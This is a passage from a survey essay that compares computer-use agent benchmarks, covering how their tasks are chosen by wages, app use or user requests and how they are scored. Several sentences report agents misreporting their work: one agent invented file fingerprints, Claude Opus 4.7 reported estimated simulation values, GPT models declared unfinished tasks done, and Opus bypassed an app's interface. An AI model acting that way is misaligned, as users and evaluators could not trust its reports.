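| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Within OSWorld 2.0, longer tasks are clearly harder, at least beyond about two hours. But GPT-5.5 completed only 24% of the shortest group of tasks, so scores are much lower than on the original OSWorld even before the tasks become very long.

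Length could still explain that drop, because "under 45 minutes" is far longer than two minutes. Suppose GPT-5.5's chance of success fell to 78.7% of its previous value with each additional two minutes of human work. It would then complete about 9% of 20-minute tasks, which is less than it managed on the shortest group. The same rule predicts almost no success at 90 minutes, where GPT-5.5 completed one task in six, so the real effect of length must be weaker for longer tasks. The calculation only shows that the drop could have happened without the new subjects.

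The kind of interaction also affects how hard a task is for agents. In a hotel booking task, a pop-up keeps moving. A person can close it almost without thinking, but the close button may have moved by the time an agent clicks. The team found that only 11.1% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. These percentages imply one and four tasks, respectively, out of only nine.

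A better experiment would include both short and long tasks in LibreOffice and in a program that agents rarely use, such as one for sheet music. If the agent did badly on even the short music tasks, the software or subject would be the likely cause. *OSWorld 2.0* has only two tasks that require its music notation program.

### What OSWorld-Pro adds by scoring each step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains 305 new tasks in three groups. One group uses programs that earlier benchmarks had neglected, another requires at least four programs, and the third runs on unusual versions of Linux. The designers therefore chose software partly by looking for gaps in other benchmarks.

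Language models generated the tasks for this benchmark, a method that had worked poorly for *OSWorld 2.0*. People then removed unclear or unsafe tasks, corrected the rest and kept only those in which each part depended on earlier ones. This dealt with the unrelated steps that the *OSWorld 2.0* team had found to be one of the problems, but it doesn't make the tasks typical of anyone's work.

The table shows the share of tasks in which each model completed every part that was possible.

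| Model | Neglected programs | Four or more programs | Unusual Linux versions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% | 28.9% |

With 305 tasks, the top score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the order of the first three agents is uncertain. But all three did well with the neglected programs, which suggests that unfamiliar software alone is a modest obstacle for the strongest agents. MiniMax M3 had scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, so a high score there can be a poor predictor of how weaker models perform elsewhere.

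The number of programs doesn't seem to explain the difficulty of *OSWorld 2.0* either. An average OSWorld-Pro task needs 3.45 programs, while one in *OSWorld 2.0* involves 2.44 programs or services. Yet Opus 4.8 completed 77.7% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks and only 20.6% of those in *OSWorld 2.0*. The exact gap means little because the two checkers apply different standards, but the comparison suggests that the difficulty comes from how much information an agent has to track and how precise the result must be.

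Wang and colleagues divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. For each step in a set of recorded runs, human annotators marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A language model then labeled the runs being scored in the same way. Its labels for whether a subgoal was complete matched the human ones 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for independent human reviewers. It was much less reliable at recognizing impossible subgoals.

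GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the possible subgoals and Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, but Opus finished more whole tasks. Sol's missed subgoals must have been spread over more tasks, so a single miss more often kept it from finishing a task.

The step labels also help developers find the cause of a low score. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions. Its clicks often missed the intended button, which would hurt its performance in both a music program and a tax form. Training it more on music or taxes would address this problem only indirectly.

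Even a fully successful run can include wasted steps that the result doesn't show. In one successful run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. Agents also differ in how quickly they give up on impossible subgoals. Opus 5 took an average of 9.5 steps on each one, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 39.8. A user would be waiting and paying during those steps for work that could not succeed.

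## CUA-World and Agents' Last Exam: choosing software and occupations by economic data

The OSWorld 2.0 team estimated what its tasks were worth in wages only after writing them. Other designers started with government data on jobs and used it to decide what to test. The data only partly determined their choices, because they had to leave out work that they couldn't put on a test machine, and they wanted variety as well as economic importance.

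### The Agent Company: from pay data to one firm

Xu and colleagues, who had criticized WebArena for reflecting the interests of computer scientists, used O\*NET to choose the jobs for *The Agent Company*. They multiplied the number of people in each job category by its median salary. Several categories were both large and well paid, including general and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers. They dropped nurses because their work is too physical for a computer benchmark, and set the benchmark in a software company, where people in the other categories might all work.

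The researchers made no further use of the pay data. They wrote the 175 tasks by consulting O\*NET's lists of what people do in each job, drawing on their own experience and brainstorming with language models. They warn that the tasks never cover a whole occupation, so the scores can't show whether a job is about to disappear.

The firm's internal websites run on GitLab and other open-source programs for files, project planning and chat. An agent can message its colleagues, played by a Claude model, to get information missing from the instruction. In one finance task, it has to find the right finance director and ask about ambiguous questions.

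The best agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. That partial score includes a bonus for finishing:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Without the bonus, the agent's average score works out to about 48% of the available points per task. This is the better figure to compare with the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, which include no such bonus.

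*The Agent Company* covers few occupation groups, even though its design started from the whole labor market. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) counted how many of the SOC's 22 civilian occupation groups each of several benchmarks simulates work from. It counted four for *The Agent Company* and five for WebArena. Neubig co-wrote both benchmarks, so he had no obvious reason to undercount.

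### How CUA-World puts a value on a program

Aggarwal and his co-authors, also at Carnegie Mellon, released a much larger collection called CUA-World in April 2026. They chose programs instead of jobs, but still started with pay. For each of 894 O\*NET occupations, they multiplied employment by the mean wage to get a wage bill, then scaled the wage bills up so that they add up to US gross domestic product (GDP).

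Every occupation gets the same multiplier, so this last step doesn't change their order. It also assigns each occupation a share of profits in proportion to its pay, regardless of how profitable its work is.

No government database lists how much each occupation uses each program, so the team relied on language models. It gave GPT-5 the occupations in batches of ten and asked what categories of software each one used. Merging duplicates left about 1,400 categories. A model then listed the programs in each category, and another model searched the web for them and removed any that didn't exist. The final catalog had about 16,600 programs.

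The value of a program is a sum over all occupations:

program's GDP = Σ (occupation's GDP × c × k × p)

Here c is the share of the occupation's work that involves computers, k is the share of that computer work belonging to the program's category, and p is the program's share of its category. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model estimate k and p using web searches. The model also set c, within limits based on O\*NET's ratings of computer use.

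The next table applies the formula to one spreadsheet program and two occupations. All the numbers are invented, including the multiplier of 2.5 that converts wages to GDP.

| | Accountants | Event planners |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Mean wage | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Wage bill | $80 billion | $6 billion |
| Occupation's GDP | $200 billion | $15 billion |
| Computer share (c) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
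| Spreadsheets' share of computer work (k) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Program's share of spreadsheets (p) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Contribution to the program's GDP** | **$56 billion** | **$0.63 billion** |

The spreadsheet program is worth $56.6 billion, almost all of it from accountants. Suppose event planners also spend a fifth of their computer time on seating plans, and half of them use the same program to do it. That program is worth $15 billion × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.9 billion. It ranks far below the spreadsheet program, even though it may be the most important program an event planner has.

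Errors in the shares multiply, so if the model overestimates each of the three by 25%, the result is nearly twice what it should be (1.25³ is about 1.95). That error wouldn't put the seating program ahead of the spreadsheet, but it could easily reverse two programs of similar value. The team says it wanted a reasonable ranking, not exact dollar amounts, and asks others not to cite its estimates as a ranking of software. The highest estimates went to Excel, Word, Chrome, Outlook and Visual Studio Code, which is at least plausible.

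### From 16,600 programs to 200

To make a benchmark that anyone can run, the team kept only programs that are free, have a graphical interface, work without an online account and need no special hardware. About 3,400 programs, or one in five of the catalog, met these criteria.

Nearly half of the catalog failed because the programs required an account with an employer or with the company that runs the service. This rules out Slack, Zoom and the hospital records system Epic, among many others. Software has been moving online for years, so a rule against accounts removes much of what people use at work.

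When a valuable program failed the test, a language model picked the closest usable one from the same category, and the substitute took its place in the ranking. For example, the pipeline valued the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service, at $79.5 billion but needed a free alternative to it. The pipeline made about 429 substitutions, and the final selection contained about 488 programs. If each substitution filled a different place, almost nine in ten of the selected programs are substitutes.

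The benchmark therefore often tests a different program from the one that the wage data shows to be important. Aggarwal and colleagues call it an open question how well results on free programs predict results on commercial ones. The answer probably depends on the category of software. Most spreadsheets work in much the same way, but a free stock-charting program has little in common with a Bloomberg Terminal.

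The team filled the places in several rounds:

| Round | Places | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Economic core | 100 | Highest value overall |
| Strategic fields | 100 | Healthcare, education, protective services, transportation |
| Science and engineering | 100 | Programs for technical occupations |
| Occupation groups | 116 | About five for each of the 22 SOC groups |
| Niche programs | 44 | Used in only one occupation or field |
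| Missing categories | 40 | Highest value among categories not yet covered |

The paper counts five tiers because it treats strategic fields and science as two halves of one tier. Only a fifth of the places went to the most valuable programs regardless of field. Value also helped set the order within the other rounds, but the designers evidently thought a list based on value alone would be too narrow.

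The team had enough computing power to build only 200 of the programs. Because of a bug in the selection code, these included 53 that the corrected procedure would not have chosen. The team kept them because they were on the longer list.

### Each program counts the same in the score

AI agents did most of the construction. One agent installed each program, loaded it with data and took screenshots to show that it worked, and another agent audited the result. The audits were necessary. In one medical laboratory program, the creating agent had made up the patient data, but the setup script listed public health agencies as the source.

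An agent then wrote five tasks for each program, and a cheaper model used these as examples to write 75 more per program. Filtering left 12,103 tasks, or about 60 per program. A separate set of long tasks, CUA-World-Long, has one for each of the 200 programs.

As a result, a program's economic value affects whether it gets into the benchmark, but not how much it counts toward the score. On the long tasks, for example, the most valuable spreadsheet program counts as much as a program for logging scuba dives.

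Weighting the score by GDP would create a different problem. Suppose ten programs had 5% of the weight each and the other 190 shared the remaining half equally. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would produce an equally precise average:

effective number of tasks = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₀₀²)

Here each w is a program's share of the weight. The result is 38, so most of the benefit of having 200 programs would be lost.

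Gemini 3 Flash assigned each finished task to an occupation, and all 22 SOC groups have at least some tasks. Some tasks are convincing, such as one in which a probation officer looks for people who have missed their check-ins. Others have only a loose connection to the job, and similar tasks can be counted under different groups, so covering all 22 is less of an achievement than it sounds. For example, two tasks edit the same entry in a dive log, one to change the dive buddy's name and the other to add a weight. The model labeled both as work for a commercial diver, but counted one under construction and the other under transportation.

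### Scores on CUA-World-Long

The launch results depended heavily on the budget. When each task was limited to 500 steps and $5, Gemini 3 Flash was the best agent, completing 7.5% of the long tasks, and GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 3.0%. GPT-5.4 usually reached the $5 limit within 100 steps. With no cost limit and up to 2,000 steps, GPT-5.4 completed 27.5% at about $18 per task, while Gemini completed 11.5%.

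Each of the 200 long tasks uses a different program, so correcting for clustered tasks doesn't change the interval for GPT-5.4's success rate, which runs from 22% to 34%. This design is good for estimating how an agent does across many kinds of software, but a single task gives very little information about any one program. The team did not solve every task itself, so some may be impossible.

A vision-language model grades each run against a checklist, using facts that the agent can't see. In one task, the agent has to add up a drone operator's flight time for October, and the model is given the correct total of 135 minutes. On 60 sampled runs, the model's verdicts matched human ones 93.3% of the time. A run scores zero if the agent bypassed the program's interface. In one run, the agent followed the right steps in a digital forensics program but invented the file fingerprints in its report,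 and the model detected this.

On the larger test set, Gemini 3 Flash completed 25.6% of tasks in general-purpose programs and 19.9% in those that need specialist knowledge. This modest gap fits the finding from OSWorld-Pro that unfamiliar software alone is not much of an obstacle for strong agents.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a quarter or half of the 200 programs and compared it with one trained on all of them. It achieved 65% to 87% of the fully trained model's improvement on the programs it had seen, but only 22% to 27% on the others. At least for small models, training on some programs improves performance on others much less. A developer who trains a model on the programs in a benchmark could therefore raise its benchmark score much more than its performance on other software.

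*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, tested four models on Aggarwal's tasks, using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.3, the team's own model, Qwen-CUA, 46.3, GPT-5.5 45.6 and the older Qwen3.7 33.1. The results table doesn't label these as pass rates or partial scores, so they can't be compared with the 27.5% at launch. Qwen-CUA's training included a wide range of professional programs, which the team set up following the *Gym-Anything* approach, so some of its 13-point lead over Qwen3.7 may come from practice on similar software.

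### Agents' Last Exam: 55 kinds of computer work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) used the same government data but ignored the wages. The Berkeley-led team says it deliberately avoided choosing industries "by economic ranking". It used the SOC as a list of the kinds of work that exist.

The team used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET for work that people can do at a computer, that requires expertise and that produces something a tester can check. After the team merged variants of the same occupation, 117 codes remained, about one in seven of the SOC's detailed occupations. The team grouped these by field, method and product into 51 subdomains. The requirement for expertise probably favored engineers over office clerks, although clerks also spend much of their day at a computer.

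The current SOC dates from 2018, so the team added four subdomains for newer kinds of work and extended seven others. It drew these additions from documents such as National Institutes of Health strategic plans and National Science Foundation reports, which are good sources for new kinds of research but are less likely to cover new jobs in fields such as online video. The final list has 55 subdomains in 13 domains, which include engineering, health, law, business, education, and visual and media arts.

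Sun and colleagues also mapped earlier benchmarks to this list and found that 16 major ones together missed 13 of the 55 subdomains. *Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55, as expected, since its own designers drew up the list. OSWorld covered five subdomains and WebArena four, but by Aggarwal's count of SOC groups, WebArena was broader, with five groups to OSWorld's three.

### Projects that experts had already finished

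More than 250 practicing experts helped create the tasks, and the team asked them to submit past projects that had taken days or weeks. Reviewers accepted each project or sent it back for changes. Engineers then turned each accepted project into a test that runs on a virtual machine, and a committee of experts checked the reference answer and the scoring. Of the 1,490 tasks, 960 came from outside submissions and the team commissioned the other 530. The team released only 150 tasks to keep developers from training on the rest.

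OSWorld 2.0 found that professionals answering questionnaires left out too many details. Finished projects solve this problem because they already include the input files and the result.

The categories come from the SOC, but the choice of projects within them still depends on whom the organizers could reach and, in large part, on those contributors' careers. Most of the institutions on the contributor list are universities, although it also includes banks such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Several of the hardest public tasks come from computational physics.

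The need for a checkable answer also limits which creative tasks can be included. The designers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nobody could say objectively whether the result was right. They would accept a task to rebuild an existing game so that its maps and characters match the original.

The published examples from the entertainment industry follow this pattern. In one, the agent has to use the notation program Dorico to turn a recording into a printed score for 27 instruments. The agent exported a sound file but not the printed score, so it got zero. In others, it has to copy a dancer-like motion from a video onto a 3D character, or combine footage of a bird with a new background to match a reference picture. These tasks all use skills from film and music production, but none requires the agent to invent anything. They have almost nothing in common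 with the entertainment tasks in Online-Mind2Web, where an agent finds a film or a song.

### Scores by difficulty and by domain

The public tasks fall into three overlapping levels of difficulty. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent earned full credit in June 2026. Codex is OpenAI's agent program, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and ALE-Claw is the team's own.

| Agent and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | All |
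|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

There are 152 different tasks, so the best score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the order of the top three is uncertain. The 2.6% corresponds to a single task.

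The near-zero scores in the last group are less significant than they look. Sun and colleagues describe the easiest level as work that current agents can partly do and the hardest as work on which most of them fail completely. If they sorted the tasks partly by how agents had performed, low scores at the hardest level are to be expected. The public set also has a larger share of the hardest tasks than the private set, and the agent they ran on the full collection scored higher there than on the public set.

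Sun and colleagues compared domains using average scores with partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55% to 85%. Both models did next best in business and law, at 50% to 55%, and worst in education, below 25%. The researchers suggest that the models have had more practice in fields close to programming.

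As in WebDS, the mix of difficulty levels could explain much of this pattern, since Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on Near-Term tasks but 11.2% on Last-Exam tasks. The 13 domains also average only about 12 public tasks each.

The team's failure analysis gives some support to the idea that knowledge matters, but less than the paper claims. The team concludes that domain knowledge is the main obstacle because about three quarters of one agent's failures came from poor understanding or a poor approach. However, only 25% were gaps in specialist knowledge. Another 30% were wrong strategies, a category that the team's own instructions reserve for mistakes not caused by ignorance of the field. In a further 17%, the agent gave up early or left out part of the work.

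### How much of the exam is computer use

Only 34% of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. Agents clicked less than this suggests, because they often used their own commands and scripts instead of a graphical program. Agents that work only from a command line can attempt 105 of the 152 tasks.

A high score could therefore come mainly from writing scripts, as with OSWorld's office tasks. Such a score would be weak evidence that the agent could use a government website or a hospital's booking system, where it may have no command line. Codex completed 24.0% of the whole set and 23.3% of the 105 command-line tasks, which implies about 26% of the other 47. Leaving those 47 out would barely change its overall score.

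Some tasks do depend on a specialist's program. In one, the agent must use the engineering program Moldex3D to simulate how molten plastic fills a mold. It has to enter the pressure settings, run four stages of analysis and report the results to within 1% of the correct values. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.48. It navigated the program and edited the pressure curve, but its most serious mistake, which a test of clicking alone would have missed, was reporting some values that it had estimated instead of taking them from a finished simulation.

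CUA-World gives no credit to an agent that bypasses the program, whereas *Agents' Last Exam* usually gives it full credit if the result is right. CUA-World is therefore better for measuring whether an agent can operate unfamiliar software, and *Agents' Last Exam* is better for measuring whether it can deliver a piece of professional work.

When the Qwen team gave its model a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard on *MyPCBench*, the model needed fewer turns, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. The team thinks the model hasn't yet learned when to switch between the command line and the graphical interface.

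### For and against economic weighting

The best argument for using pay data is that it comes from outside the field. CUA-World includes tasks on a fertilizer catalog and a wastewater control panel, which university researchers would be unlikely to think of. A later study of 43 agent benchmarks found that they concentrate heavily on programming, so some outside correction seems necessary. Weighting by wages is also the right method for estimating how much paid work agents could take over.

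Choosing software by economic data leaves out much of what people do on computers, because unpaid use doesn't count. An accountant who completes a client's tax return adds to the weight of tax software, but a client who completes the same return at home does not. Applying for a benefit, booking a doctor's appointment and choosing a film are left out for the same reason. These benchmarks cover entertainment and government only through the jobs people do in them.

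Even within paid work, wages are a poor measure of what is at stake. A caseworker who decides whether a family gets housing support earns much less than a financial manager, so the caseworker's software gets less weight per user. The people affected by a mistake might rank the two differently. CUA-World partly makes up for this with separate places for healthcare, education and protective services, but its designers chose them based on their own judgment of what matters rather than on wage data.

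The formula also uses time spent in a program as a measure of its value. If an engineer spends hours a day on email and ten minutes a month in a program that checks whether a bridge will hold, email gets nearly all the weight.

All the data describes the United States. A benchmark based on Indian or Brazilian employment would give different weights to farming, manufacturing and public administration, and people there may use different programs for the same job. Aggarwal's method could work in any country with good employment statistics, but it would need new estimates of which programs people use. Language models may have less information about software that is popular mainly outside the English-speaking world.

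Those estimates need checking more than any other part of the method, even for the United States. The employment and wage figures come from large official surveys, but the shares used to turn them into a ranking of programs are a model's estimates from the web. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report comparing these estimates with records of what people install and open at work, which would be a good test.

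A designer who wanted to include unpaid tasks could weight tasks by hours instead of wages, using a source such as the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did over a day. Streaming video would then get a very large weight, but tax returns would still get almost none because they take only one evening a year.

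## OS-MAP and MyPCBench: choosing tasks from what people use and ask for

Records of what people do on their devices cover activities that wage data leaves out, such as watching films, filing tax returns and ordering takeaways. *OS-MAP*, a desktop benchmark from 2025, took its domains from statistics on app use. *MyPCBench*, which a Carnegie Mellon team released in June 2026, took its tasks from what users of a personal AI assistant said they wanted it to do.

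### From phone statistics to six desktop domains

*OS-MAP* starts from *State of Mobile 2025*, a report on phone apps by the analytics company Sensor Tower. It drops categories it considers specific to phones, such as payments, and adds ones that matter on a desktop, such as office work. The result is six domains: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management.

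The team divided the domains into scenarios by matching the report's app subcategories with activities in an OECD database on how people use computers and the internet. The result was 18 narrower needs and 45 scenarios, such as managing a calendar. Experts then chose tasks for the scenarios, with ideas from language models. They kept only clear, repeatable tasks that didn't depend on real accounts or change anything on outside services.

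The usage data had less influence on the tasks than this procedure suggests. Of the 416 tasks, 255 come from OSWorld, whose designers took most of their tasks from help forums and tutorials. The team sorted these 255 into its scenarios and wrote the other 161 to fill scenarios that had too few. It used the statistics to help choose the scenarios, but the number of tasks in each doesn't depend on how much time people spend on it.

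Phone statistics are also a questionable guide to what people want from a desktop agent. People pay for things on computers too, so dropping payments removed a real desktop activity. Heavy use of an app also doesn't mean people want an agent to use it for them. Someone who watches videos for two hours every evening may only need help finding one.

The entertainment tasks have to be of this second kind. In one example that seems to be an entertainment task, the user wants all of Taylor Swift's albums, but the agent searches only for the album called *Taylor Swift*. In another, the agent must resize a display and switch to theater mode. Theater mode hides the size control, so the agent has to reverse the order given in the instruction. Both examples test whether an agent can operate a media player or website, and neither requires it to judge what the user would enjoy.

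### Scores by level of difficulty

*OS-MAP* breaks results down by how much the agent has to work out for itself, and reports no scores for its six domains. The best agent in the 2025 tests used GPT-4o to plan and a smaller model, GUI-Actor, to find the right place to click.

| What the agent must do | Tasks | GPT-4o with GUI-Actor | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow step-by-step instructions | 25 | 40.0% | 96.0% |
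| Plan a task in predictable conditions | 234 | 15.1% | 74.8% |
| Adapt when something unexpected happens | 115 | 1.8% | 65.2% |
| Coordinate a long task across programs | 42 | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| **All** | **416** | **11.5%** | **71.9%** |

Current agents would probably do far better than these scores, because most of the tasks come from OSWorld, where the best agents have since passed 80%.

The benchmark also defines three scopes of generalization. A narrow agent handles one scenario, a domain-level agent handles several scenarios in the same domain, and a general agent does so in most or all of the six domains. The benchmark has no scores for these scopes either. A chart places well-known agents along the scale, but the team describes the positions as approximate and subjective.

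Scores for single scenarios would have meant little, because each scenario has only about nine tasks on average. Domain scores would have been more useful, because each domain averages 69 tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, small enough to reveal a large weakness in entertainment or study.

### From 2,749 use cases to 184 tasks

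*OS-MAP* excludes real accounts and acknowledges that this also excludes much of what people would ask a personal assistant to do. *MyPCBench* consists largely of such tasks. Its designers read 2,749 anonymized and paraphrased use cases from the Discord community of OpenClaw, an AI assistant for personal computers. They dropped near-duplicates, requests that no simulated computer could fulfill (such as "call my mom"), and requests that needed an app the benchmark didn't have. A coding agent helped rewrite the rest to fit the benchmark's simulated user, and at least two team members checked each task.

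The benchmark has about one task for every 15 use cases, or 184 in total. Removing near-duplicates makes sense for a test, but it also removes evidence of how common each request was. If 300 people wanted help sorting their email and one person wanted to plan a fan club's watch party, each request could become one task. The benchmark therefore shows the range of people's requests better than it shows how common each one is.

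The list of apps also limits the range of tasks. The team built 17 web applications, modeled on services such as Gmail, WhatsApp, Chase, TurboTax, DoorDash, Airbnb and Uber. None of them plays music or video, and none is a government or medical service, so a request to make a playlist or renew a passport could not become a task. The team chose the apps partly by reading the same community's posts, so some of these gaps may reflect what its members wanted.

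One of the apps is a prediction market, where people bet on future events. According to an earlier draft of *MyPCBench*, 22 tasks involve it, almost as many as the 28 that involve shopping. A random sample of adults would be unlikely to produce that ratio.

### Why these tasks need an invented owner

One *MyPCBench* task is to find out what the user usually tips on food delivery, and another is to work out whether the user can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados. A tester could not sensibly run such tasks on a real person's accounts. The agent would see private data and might send real money, and nobody could reset the bank account afterward. The right answer would also differ from one tester to the next. A new account on a live site would solve the privacy problem, but it would have no history of tips to check.

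Self-hosted copies can be reset, but their data also has to be consistent across apps. To judge whether the trips are affordable, an agent may need the bookings, the credit card balance and the calendar. If the airline listed a flight as paid but the bank had no record of the payment, the question might have no correct answer.

MyPCBench therefore gives the whole computer one fictional owner, based on Michael Scott, the office manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. A single file describes his job, friends, finances, habits and travel, and a program uses it to fill every app. His trip to Philadelphia, for instance, produces a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails, some chat messages and a browsing history. He has 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 402 food orders. The apps also stay consistent while the agent works, so a new food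 order adds a charge at the bank and a confirmation email.

Some of the inconsistencies are deliberate. The file includes planted contradictions, which test whether an agent checks more than one source before it answers.

Michael Scott is one person, so his computer can't show how an agent would handle the records of a student, a pensioner or someone with three part-time jobs. The designers say that changing the computer's owner requires only another file, but someone would also have to write tasks to suit the new owner. They deliberately avoided sensitive data, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle information about a medical diagnosis or a divorce.

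### Where agents fell behind

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, completing 55.4% of the tasks. The table gives binary completion from the earlier draft of *MyPCBench*.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out one specific action | 64 | 66% | 47% | 52% |
| Coordinate work in several apps | 48 | 44% | 23% | 4% |
| Check one source against others | 25 | 40% | 40% | 4% |
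| Add up records or write a report | 23 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Look up one fact | 13 | 54% | 38% | 54% |
| Work out a habit from past records | 11 | 82% | 64% | 0% |
| **All** | **184** | **55.4%** | **39.1%** | **23.9%** |

GPT-5.4 matched Opus at looking up single facts and came fairly close on single actions, such as sending a friend $100. But it completed only four of the other 107 tasks, which require the agent to combine records or work in several apps. A benchmark limited to single lookups and single actions would have shown little of this difference.

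In these tests, the Claude models had a command line but GPT-5.4 did not. The team gave every model a command line for the released version, and GPT-5.4 mini's score rose only from 18.5% to 19.0%, so the missing command line probably explains little of the gap, at least for the smaller model. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 29.3% and completed five of the 11 tasks about habits.

Tasks that involved more apps were harder for every model. Opus completed 66% of single-app tasks but 36% of those with seven or more apps, while GPT-5.4's rate fell from 41% to zero. The GPT models often declared a task finished before it was. In one case, GPT-5.4 worked through nine apps but never opened the one where it was supposed to reserve a table.

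Claude's typical mistake was to bypass the apps. On one task, Opus sent 55 commands directly to a project-planning app's server and never opened the projects on screen, though the scoring criteria required it to. A user who only wanted the information might not mind.

Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from July 15, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first at 62.0%, followed by Qwen-CUA at 58.7% and Opus 4.6 at 58.2%. Two GPT-5.6 models share fourth place at 55.4%. The first two scores come from the Qwen team's own tests, which allowed 200 steps, while the other three agents had 100.

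The older models' scores have also changed. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 39.1% to 50.5%, but its average number of steps stayed at 45.8, so the same runs were probably rescored with a different checker or different criteria. The 11-point change is larger than the gap between first and fifth place, so launch scores should not be compared with leaderboard scores.

### What people use agents for

A benchmark based on demand should resemble what people use agents for. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides some evidence of that use by classifying 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, and let an agent take actions such as searching for tickets or sending an email. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools, and packages made up mainly of such tools received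 90% of downloads. Art and culture accounted for 3% of the tools, and packages made up mainly of those received less than 1% of downloads.

These download figures measure what developers install and leave out the ready-made connections in consumer chatbots, so they don't show that a demand-based benchmark should be almost entirely about programming. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. On a registry that counts uses rather than downloads, the IT share was about 80%.

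Stein's data is least informative about general tools for operating a browser or computer, which matter most here. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyze data, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, largely because of these general tools. A developer can use the same browser tool to test a website or to buy concert tickets, and Stein's method can't distinguish the two uses.

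Data from browser agents is more directly relevant. Stein reproduces figures from July to October 2025 for Comet, a browser agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 30.4% of queries, and arts, design and entertainment for 4.8%. Productivity and learning were the main uses. Comet's use is evidently much broader than the download figures suggest, and it matches the mixture of errands and office work in *MyPCBench* better than it matches a benchmark made up of programming tasks.

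Comet's users were still far from typical. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 1.8% of the world's workers but accounted for 28.8% of Comet's users. This comparison exaggerates the difference if most users live in rich countries, where such jobs are more common. A programmer may also use Comet to book a restaurant, so users' occupations are indirect evidence of what they asked for.

### Whether current demand is a good guide

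Sampling tasks by demand has an advantage over choosing them by wages or website traffic because it starts with something a person wanted an agent to do. It can include unpaid chores and combinations of apps that a researcher might not think of, and it leaves out functions that nobody wants to delegate.

However, people tend to stop asking for things that don't work. Suppose they want help equally often in two domains, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. If they make requests in proportion to the success rates, three quarters of the requests will come from the first domain. The agent's score on a sample of those requests will be

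0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

although it would complete only 60% of what people want. With any number of equally wanted domains, the same assumption gives

overstatement = variance of the success rates / average success rate

which here is 0.09 / 0.60, or 15 points. The problem disappears if an agent is equally good at everything, and it grows as its abilities become more uneven. Real users don't follow such an exact rule, but the direction of the error is probably right.

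The *MyPCBench* results suggest that this effect has limits. The best agent at launch failed 45% of the tasks, so OpenClaw's users apparently also asked for things that agents don't do reliably. The rewriting may have made some requests harder, though, since one task involves 19 applications.

Requests also depend on what people believe agents can do. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed how companies marketed 102 commercial agents, then had 31 people try representative tasks on two of them, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations. A record of requests will leave out tasks that people don't know they can delegate.

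One response is to study people who face fewer obstacles. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, includes OpenAI's own staff as a possible preview of future use. These employees have no usage limits and share tips about what the system can do. But they work at an AI company, so their requests may not be a good guide to what a nurse or a retired bus driver will want. Asking people who don't use agents which computer chores they put off last month would probably reveal more about unmet demand.

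Like hours of use, the frequency of a task is a poor measure of its importance, and better sampling won't fix that. A benchmark weighted by demand would rarely test whether an agent can apply for disability benefits, which a person may do only once in a lifetime.

### The same task from different users

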